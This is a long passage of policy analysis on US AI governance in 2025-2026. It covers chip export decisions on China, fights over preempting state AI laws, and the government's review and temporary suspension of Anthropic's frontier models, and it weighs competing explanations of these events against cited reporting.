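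## Chip exports and state AI laws, where accelerationists and China hawks disagreed

Accelerationists, hawks and companies could all welcome the repeal of Biden's order, but they later disagreed about whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China and whether Washington should stop states from regulating AI.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Chip sales to China | State AI laws |
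|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Looser limits, because limits on trade slow technology down | Washington blocks them, and people who distrust AI object |
| Security | Tighter limits, at least on chips better than China's own | Washington blocks them, and the firmest China hawks approve |
| Industry | Looser limits, if Nvidia has better access to Trump than its opponents | Washington blocks them, as most large AI companies want |
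| Merger | Broad agreement | Broad agreement |

The explanations predict different policies on chip exports. Because Anthropic and Nvidia asked for opposite things, the industry explanation predicts an outcome there only with an added claim about which company had more influence. The explanations mostly agree in predicting that the federal government would try to override state AI laws, so the useful evidence is who supported doing so. If fear of China makes people want fewer rules, the senators most hostile to China should have been the keenest to override the states.

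### Why hawks want to keep chips from China

Developers need chips both to train AI models and to run them for users (inference). Most other ingredients of AI are hard to keep in one country, since researchers publish their methods and engineers change jobs. Chips are physical goods, and a few American companies design the best ones, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. Hawks therefore see chips as the part of AI that the US can most easily deny to China.

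Biden's October 2022 export controls and their later revisions restricted chips mainly by how fast they calculate. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay within those limits. In a number format common in training, it performs about 148 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. Training a model on H20s would therefore take almost seven times as long as on the same number of H100s.

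Inference depends more on memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights, so for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights

The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, and the H100 reads 3.35. If a model's weights take up 40 gigabytes, the H20 can produce at most 100 tokens a second and the H100 about 84. So the H20 is a good chip for inference, though a weak one for training. Inference became more important once reasoning models such as R1 started writing thousands of tokens before answering.

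### From the H20 limit to the H200 sales

At first the administration did what the security explanation predicts. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that H20 sales to China would need a license. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that the limit was indefinite and also covered AMD's MI308 chip. The H20 connects to other chips at high speed, so officials worried that Chinese buyers would use it to build supercomputers. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, but the charge came to $4.5 billion, in a quarter in which the company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (NVIDIA, 2025). The limit shows that the administration was not then doing whatever Nvidia wanted.

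On 13 May the Commerce Department repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. Biden had issued the rule in his last week in office to control chip exports worldwide, with the easiest terms for close allies. Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that it also covered the weights of some closed models. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as "second-tier". The same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

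The repeal does little to show which explanation is stronger. Accelerationists could welcome it as the end of a burdensome rule, and Nvidia gained customers. Hawks had reasons both to support and to oppose it, since they wanted allies to buy American but worried that Chinese companies would get chips through third countries.

The real reversal came in July, when NVIDIA announced after Huang met Trump in Washington that the government had promised to license H20 sales to China. On 15 July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the decision on CNBC. He wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" and called the H20 roughly America's "fourth best" chip, according to *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025).

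In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated him down, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). AMD agreed to the same share. Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) described the arrangement as potentially unconstitutional, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the rate of sales before the April limit, Nvidia's share would have brought in about $690 million a quarter. The government probably collected far less, because Lutnick's use of the word "addicted" had angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

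On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, so Lutnick's description of the H20 did not apply to it. Trump's decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). From January 2026 officials considered each application separately, subject to security conditions. Nvidia had to ship the chips from Taiwan to China through the US so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

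Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but for months almost no chips reached them. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent got their first H200s in August under Chinese import licenses. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

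Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume, but she did not say why.

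Kress had just replaced Huang, who resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that the executive's former company, Megaspeed, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, through which Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centers that use American chips. Data centers abroad that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their users. Exporters also need additional licenses to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the measure as an interim final rule that would greatly increase scrutiny of such sales.

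### The case for selling and the hawks' answer

Nvidia and its allies in the administration think America wins if the world runs on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their code for Nvidia's software, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and money. In their view, a sale to China earns money for American research and keeps a customer away from Huawei. If the US refuses to sell, Huawei gets the customer, uses the income to improve its chips, and eventually competes in other countries too. Nvidia wrote in July 2025 that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", meaning the whole set of American chips, software and models. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China's market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

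David Sacks reasons in much the same way, and Phenomenal World describes him as the leader of the technology-business camp on chip exports.

Twenty former officials and policy researchers opposed the H20 sales in a letter to Lutnick on 28 July 2025, which the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI 2025). The signatories included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had praised the Action Plan for removing red tape. The signatories argued that the H20 outperforms even the H100 at inference and that China's army would use it, and they warned that other countries would ask for similar concessions.

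Their best argument was that the capacity to make chips was scarce. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which need many of the same components and factories as the newer chips that American companies were waiting for, so every H20 made for China could leave less capacity to make chips for American developers. Anyone who opposes a safety review because it would delay US developers by a month should worry at least as much about a chip shortage, which slows research directly. The argument would be weaker if Nvidia was selling H20s it had already made, which may have been the case, since its $4.5 billion charge was partly for excess stock.

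The main disagreement was over which chips to compare the H20 with. Lutnick had compared it with America's best chips. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, argued that it should be compared with the chips China could make in large numbers, which it far surpassed. The committee also credited H20s with making R1 possible, although DeepSeek had said it trained the model mainly on H800s. Moolenaar proposed an export limit just above China's own capability that would rise with it. This would let American companies keep some Chinese customers without greatly improving China's AI.

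Moolenaar's proposal is closer to Lutnick's position than their quarrel suggests. Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead" of what China could build so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips. Both men accepted some sales and wanted to limit Huawei's share of the market, but disagreed about how far ahead of Chinese chips the exported chips should be. The H200 was much further ahead than the H20, and it is hard to see how Moolenaar's rule could have allowed it.

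China's reaction complicated both sides' arguments. Beijing restricted chip imports even though Chinese companies were short of computing power, and selling chips can't make Chinese developers dependent if their government won't let them buy many. But the restrictions also suggest that Chinese officials took the danger of dependence seriously, as Lutnick had hoped they would have to. The hawks' fear that American chips would transform Chinese AI is largely untested, because most of the licensed chips stayed outside the mainland.

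### Whether the reversals refute the security explanation

*Great Power Antinomies*, an essay in the political-economy magazine Phenomenal World, treats the July reversal as a break between China hawks and the technology right, who had previously agreed. It traces that agreement to the consensus Trump and Biden built after 2017, when limits on China seemed compatible with American profits. In March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company dared to suggest selling China the leading American hardware. By September, executives were openly asking for wider markets abroad. The essay describes the hawks as "true believers" in a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism, and the technology right as business leaders who supported export controls only as long as the controls did not cost them too much. It concludes that the definition of national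 security changes to suit the needs of business.

The essay appeared in October 2025, two months before Trump approved H200 sales, a decision that fits its argument well. It is less convincing about whether the controls worked. According to the essay, either DeepSeek made R1 without restricted chips, so innovation does not depend on American hardware, or it obtained them anyway, so the controls failed. This leaves out the possibility that controls slow a country down without stopping it. The essay also calls R1 a success in the apparent absence of American-designed chips, but DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips. The essay infers motives from interests, which is reasonable for Nvidia but less so for Sacks, who was not selling chips.

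The reversals refute a simple version of the security explanation, in which Trump's officials adopted both the goals and the methods of the earlier consensus. Nearly all the hawks who had built that consensus opposed the H20 decision. But officials who wanted to beat China by selling it chips still shared the hawks' goal. Krishnan and Sacks had also defined the race as a contest for customers, so Lutnick is less likely to have invented this theory just to excuse a favor to Nvidia.

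The terms of the deals are a better reason for doubt. A 25 percent tariff does not reduce the danger if H200s in China threaten American security, and it discourages sales that serve American interests if the chips make China dependent on American technology. The fee makes most sense as the price of a concession, which is how Trump described the 15 percent. According to OPB, he recalled telling Huang that the country should get something in return for the "release" he was giving Nvidia. A defender could reply that demand was strong enough for the fee to come out of Nvidia's profits without reducing sales, but this would explain only why the fee did little harm.

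Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, promised in May 2025 to keep American technology "out of the hands of our adversaries". He later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An official who privately shared the older hawks' fears is very unlikely to have done that, but one who believed Lutnick's theory might have.

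Trade bargaining explains much of the timing. In the spring of 2025, China answered Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American factories and weapons makers need. Lutnick said renewed H20 sales were part of the negotiations over these metals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). Two senior House Democrats condemned using chip controls as a "negotiating chip" in House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (2025). The H200 decision followed a summit. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions involving Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

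None of the four explanations of the deregulatory turn includes this bargaining, which grew out of Trump's tariffs. The bargaining is compatible with a concern for security, since a country that needs rare earths for weapons might reasonably trade second-rate chips for them. But such a trade would also mean that the lead in AI was one interest among several and Trump was willing to give up some of it. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that leading in AI is a national security imperative.

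Bargaining does not easily explain the November 2026 rule, since the Commerce Department issued it on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule long-awaited and linked it to the Huang affair. Moolenaar welcomed it in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Congress had also been pressing for it, and the House had already passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Hawks could therefore still win, at least when Nvidia's influence was at its lowest. But the rule does not ban direct sales of the H200, which had paused because Nvidia stopped shipping the chip.

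The accelerationist explanation correctly predicts looser limits, but the arrangement was far from free trade. Officials chose the buyers, reviewed each application and took a share of the proceeds. Accelerationists who doubt that officials can direct technology would have little reason to admire this arrangement. Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's bargaining explain these details better than any principle about technological progress.

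### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to a new $500 million fund so that it would satisfy the rules for budget bills. States would have had to pause their AI laws to receive the money. Cruz and Lutnick both defended the moratorium as a way to win the AI race. They argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American developers, while Chinese developers had to satisfy only one national government. Two weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Lutnick defended chip sales to Chinese developers on television.

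Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws protecting children and musicians. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, but she then decided the exceptions were too weak and proposed removing the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. More than 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium, according to Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025).

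The count overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other senators who had supported the provision voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. The governors' position is better evidence of opposition because they took it while the outcome was still uncertain. But a Republican governor might object to losing state powers to Washington on any subject.

### China hawks who opposed the moratorium

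Several of the best-known Republican opponents of the moratorium were also hard on China. Josh Hawley had proposed banning trade in AI technology with China that January. He also wrote the law that banned TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, from federal devices. Blackburn visited Taiwan in August 2022, despite Beijing's objections. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against the moratorium on his show. In 2019 he had helped found the Committee on the Present Danger: China, named after a Cold War group that warned of the Soviet threat.

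Cruz was no softer on China than Hawley. In August 2020 China's government sanctioned both men, along with other American politicians. Five years later they took opposite sides on the moratorium, so hostility to China did not determine a Republican senator's position on state AI laws. This is a serious problem for the security explanation, which depends on fear of China making people want fewer rules.

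Hawley and Bannon differed from Cruz mostly over technology companies. They distrust these companies and would restrict them both at home and in China, which is consistent with believing that the companies put profit before the country. Cruz sees the companies as the means of beating China. Like AI safety advocates, Hawley and Bannon also wanted rules on AI, although they had little else in common with the Democratic donors who funded some of the safety advocacy.

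Professional security experts, who may be a better test of the security explanation than populists like Hawley, Blackburn and Bannon, were divided on the Action Plan, which threatened the funding of states with burdensome AI rules. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs Schmidt's SCSP, praised the plan in July 2025 as a critical part of winning the technological competition. But Mina Narayanan of CSET told Defense One that it could discourage state activity that national security depends on, such as training workers and sharing information about new AI risks.

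Defense One gives another security argument for state laws. Many states and cities limit facial recognition, and Chinese companies dominate the world market for surveillance cameras and facial-recognition software. If the federal government discourages those limits, local police may buy products that expose Americans' data to China. The argument applies only to facial-recognition laws, but those laws could help against China without slowing any frontier lab.

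### What Republican voters want

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that worries about human extinction from AI, released a poll of Republican voters. In it, 79% favored government safety testing of AI models before release, and 87% favored letting the government block models that pose a national security threat. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported these results but not the sample size or the exact wording of the questions.

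The wording is probably a bigger problem than the sample. If the institute polled 1,000 people, the margin of error on the 79% would be only about 2.5 points. But the institute campaigns for such rules, and telling respondents that a model threatens national security gives them the main reason to block it. Neither result measures whether voters would accept slower progress or a smaller lead over China in exchange for the rules. The questions were also about federal powers, so a voter could agree with both and still want Washington to override state laws.

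Even with these limits, the results make it unlikely that Trump was following his voters' wishes when he opposed binding rules. They also suggest that national security concerns can lead Republicans to accept regulation. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed an open letter that month, organized by the conservative group Humans First, asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before release.

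### From the December 2025 order to the next Congress

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump backed them and warned that China would "easily catch" the US without a single federal standard. Congress left the measure out of its annual defense bill, and on 11 December Trump signed the order against state AI laws. He cited competition with China as a reason to override the states, but three days earlier he had approved the H200 sales, which let China buy much better American chips than it could before.

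The order's Justice Department task force has the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with laws the administration considers "onerous" could lose broadband money, but only what is left after they have paid to build networks. Trump also asked for a bill that would override state AI laws but told officials to exempt those on child safety. This exemption met one of Blackburn's objections, so the White House had evidently learned that arguments about China would not be enough to pass a bill.

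Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that no major federal attempt to override the states since then has produced a statute either. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for Congress to adopt. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

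Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over its 2024 law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. But Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, so he may have wanted a weaker law anyway.

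Other states were still passing new AI rules six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill on frontier AI, which died in the state senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter. Fiefia still went on to defeat a sitting state senator and win a seat in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though many factors can decide a single local race.

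Congress has meanwhile changed what it would offer in return for overriding state AI laws. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. That month Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A senator could support that bill because of China and still be voting for stricter federal regulation than Biden imposed.

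In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan began in June with a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

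Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan has already proposed a different approach. Her plan of 19 November would make the federal law a minimum (floor preemption) and let states keep any law that protects people more. Companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which supporters of the moratorium had said would help China.

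## The 2026 disputes over reviewing and slowing frontier models

When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later the department cited national security in an order that led an American company to shut off its two best models. By then security officials wanted to examine frontier models before release, and by September the heads of several frontier labs wanted the industry to slow down. Concern about China, opposition to regulation and the labs' own preferences were now often reasons for different policies.

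### Mythos and the return of safety reviews

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. The conservative site NewsBusters noted in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) that Mythos had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in large technology companies' products. Anthropic decided against a public release and instead shared the model with the government and, through its Project Glasswing program, with selected technology companies and financial institutions, so that they could fix their systems before hackers had such a tool.

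Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a quick change of mind among officials. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to search Microsoft products for weaknesses. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, partly for security reasons. Officials were also discussing a formal government review of new models, which they had mocked when the idea was Biden's.

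These officials had a reason to ignore Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using its models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose" and wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using its models in government work. For a while, some officials were removing Anthropic's products from the government while others were trying to get Mythos for more agencies. People rarely accept a warning from a company they are fighting unless they find it convincing, so the officials' acceptance of Anthropic's warning is good evidence that fear for national security was sincere and could push the administration toward oversight.

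David Sacks gave the best accelerationist reply on his podcast in May. He accepted that the worries about Mythos were legitimate, but said government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because the labs were already withholding such models. He thought "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. His argument depends on every lab continuing to withhold such models. Kahn reported that OpenAI already had GPT-5.5, a model almost as capable as Mythos, and was sharing it under looser limits than Anthropic's.

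Officials who wanted some oversight disagreed about its form. Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new drugs. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him and said the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos.

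### The order Trump called off

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, the White House called off the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that most of a leaked draft concerned the government's own defenses, such as stronger protection for federal networks, more cybersecurity staff and a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws.

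The part on frontier models was voluntary. The NSA would design secret tests of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. A developer could ask whether its new model reached the threshold and, if it did, could give the government access for up to 90 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early so they could repair their own systems. The drafters added a clause stating that none of this authorized compulsory licensing or approval.

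Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the AI executive order. He said that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He also mentioned jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*.

Everything reported about Trump's private reasons for the delay comes from anonymous sources. One said in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The same source said that Sacks "hated it" too, and called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". Officials told other reporters that Sacks had called Trump that morning without telling White House staff, who thought he supported the order. According to Politico's sources, Sacks warned that voluntary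 reviews could turn into licensing in practice, that a later administration could make them compulsory, and that America would lose ground to China.

Semafor, also relying on unnamed sources, reported that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had persuaded the White House to drop the order. It attributed their success to "the accelerationist crowd", including officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff. Musk called a similar report in The Washington Post false, writing that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Meta also said Zuckerberg and Trump had talked only afterward. Axios reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which may be compatible with both denials if Trump decided early enough. Some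 of Nextgov's sources gave a different explanation, that several chief executives could not attend.

The account of Sacks's call is the most reliable of these. Several outlets reported it, although they may have talked to the same people, and the objections match what he had said on his podcast. The Axios quotation is weaker evidence because its source thought the order was unnecessary, and opponents of a policy often believe that the president rejected it for their own reasons. If the quotation is accurate, it partly supports the accelerationist explanation, since "doomers" is the movement's word for its opponents. But Trump opposed regulation long before e/acc existed, and "just hates regulation" describes an ordinary Republican at least as well as an accelerationist.

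Semafor's report comes closest to identifying accelerationists inside the government and what they achieved. But Hassett, who ran one of the two offices it mentions, had just proposed a stricter system than the one in the draft. His staff may have disagreed with him, or he may have changed his mind.

Defenders of the security explanation can point out that the reason Trump gave publicly made sense. By a rough calculation, a 90-day delay for review could use up a third or more of the lead that Sacks estimated, and Sacks reportedly also raised China among his objections. But the people responsible for security had spent weeks negotiating the order and wanted Trump to sign it. That day's events suggest that Trump found the race argument more persuasive than the security agencies did.

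The industry explanation doesn't easily account for the divisions among companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored the order, though technology companies had asked for a review of 14 days rather than 90, according to The Information. If Musk and Zuckerberg did oppose it, access to Trump mattered more than what the industry as a whole wanted. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that American AI policy depends on who talked to the president last. The merger explanation fits these events poorly because it predicts mild disputes, although Sacks did combine the two sets of ideas by treating licensing as both wrong in principle and helpful to China.

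### The order Trump signed

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after calling off the ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes it the same way. The most important change was to the length of the review.

| | Biden's order of 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2026 |
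|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty | To report training plans, security measures and safety tests | None | None |
| Models affected | At first, those above 10^26 operations | Those above a threshold on secret hacking tests | Those above a threshold on secret hacking tests |
| Government access to the model | None required | Voluntary, up to 90 days | Voluntary, up to 30 days |
| Licensing | None | Explicitly ruled out | Explicitly ruled out |

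Sacks, who had reportedly stopped the first version, praised the second. He called the shorter period "a game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases. He also said he and the officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to small updates.

Trump's stated reason for rejecting the May draft, the lead over China, became more credible when he signed the June order. If he had rejected the draft because he hates all regulation, or because doomers wanted it, he should have rejected the June order too. A president worried about delay would be more likely to accept 30 days after refusing 90. The draft Sacks opposed already had the clause against licensing, and nothing in the new version made it harder for a future president to make reviews compulsory. Sacks seems to have cared more about delay than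 about the principle, or to have settled for what he could get.

Industry interests could also explain the same facts. Companies wanted a 14-day review, the security agencies wanted 90 days, and Trump chose a number in between. Companies benefit from speed regardless of competition with China, so the shorter review doesn't show whose interest it served. The text of the order does not name China, though the White House mentions theft by "adversaries" and says that cybersecurity enhances America's "global AI dominance".

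Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from the hands-off approach. It went further than Biden's order in one respect, because officials would get the model itself and not just a report on it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as a continuation of Trump's preference for governing through his own discretion and deals with powerful companies, and argues that it gave both sides something. The 30 days run until a developer shares its model with trusted partners, not until the public gets it. Nobody defined a trusted partner or said how long the partners' early access would last. The government and a few leading companies could therefore keep a model among themselves and shut out smaller competitors.

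That is the strongest version of the industry explanation for June, and OpenAI's behavior partly supports it. Altman endorsed the order, and on the same day OpenAI published a paper proposing its own system of oversight. But OpenAI also said it would push for compulsory evaluations, which weakens the explanation because the company could hardly count on controlling them once Congress made them law. The article replies that making them compulsory would only strengthen the leading companies' position.

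### Export controls on an American company

On Friday 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed a voluntary order, his administration sent Anthropic a compulsory one. The company had just released Fable 5, a public version of its newest Mythos model with safeguards meant to block the hacking abilities. The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

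The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it probably rested on a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a license for particular exports. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, but applying one to all non-Americans worldwide was unprecedented.

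Anthropic understood that officials acted because they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report about it, and the White House worried that China could gain access to the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too.

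The security explanation accounts for this action best, but here fear of China, which the race argument uses to oppose regulation, led officials to stop an American company from selling its best product. At the time, they were letting Chinese companies buy advanced American chips. Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, wrote on X that it was strange to export chips to China while keeping American models from Britain. He said he could not tell whether he was watching "lawfare against Anthropic" or "extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, thought the order would drive Chinese-born researchers at American labs back to China, which would hurt America in the race.

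Ball's first possibility, that the government was punishing Anthropic, fits none of the four explanations. The February dispute and the public attacks on Anthropic by Sacks and by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, point to a motive. The government had also singled out Anthropic for a weakness that, by the company's account, other models shared.

Later events make it less likely that punishment fully explains the controls. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that OpenAI meanwhile delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. So officials were also restraining Anthropic's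 main rival, though with a request rather than the kind of order they gave Anthropic.

In the letter that lifted the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. These promises resembled the reporting duty that Trump had abolished, except that they applied to one company and came from a private bargain. Both labs said they disliked the method more than the oversight. Anthropic wanted a fair legal process through which the government could block unsafe models, and Altman accepted extensive testing but not "the government picking the customers".

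The emergency measure lasted eighteen days and changed no general policy, as an accelerationist could point out. But a lab that receives a voluntary request now has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

### The labs ask to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted the labs to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He argued that one company acting alone would not be enough, so democratic governments should coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported him. Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement, according to Garekar.

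Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", as ABC News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". A day later he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, called the danger "a hoax" and told the audience that robots were not going to take over the world. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

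Trump had given two independent reasons for not slowing down. The first was the accelerationists' view of doomers, that the danger is imaginary, which would be a reason not to slow down even if China had no AI industry. The second was the race argument, that competition with China might justify accepting the danger even if it is real. He offered both within two days, so his words can't show which he would have kept if he had to give one up.

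Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, based his argument more purely on security: he thought that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat. Unlike Trump, he accepted that there was a risk to weigh against keeping the lead, and agreed that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it would not get out of control.

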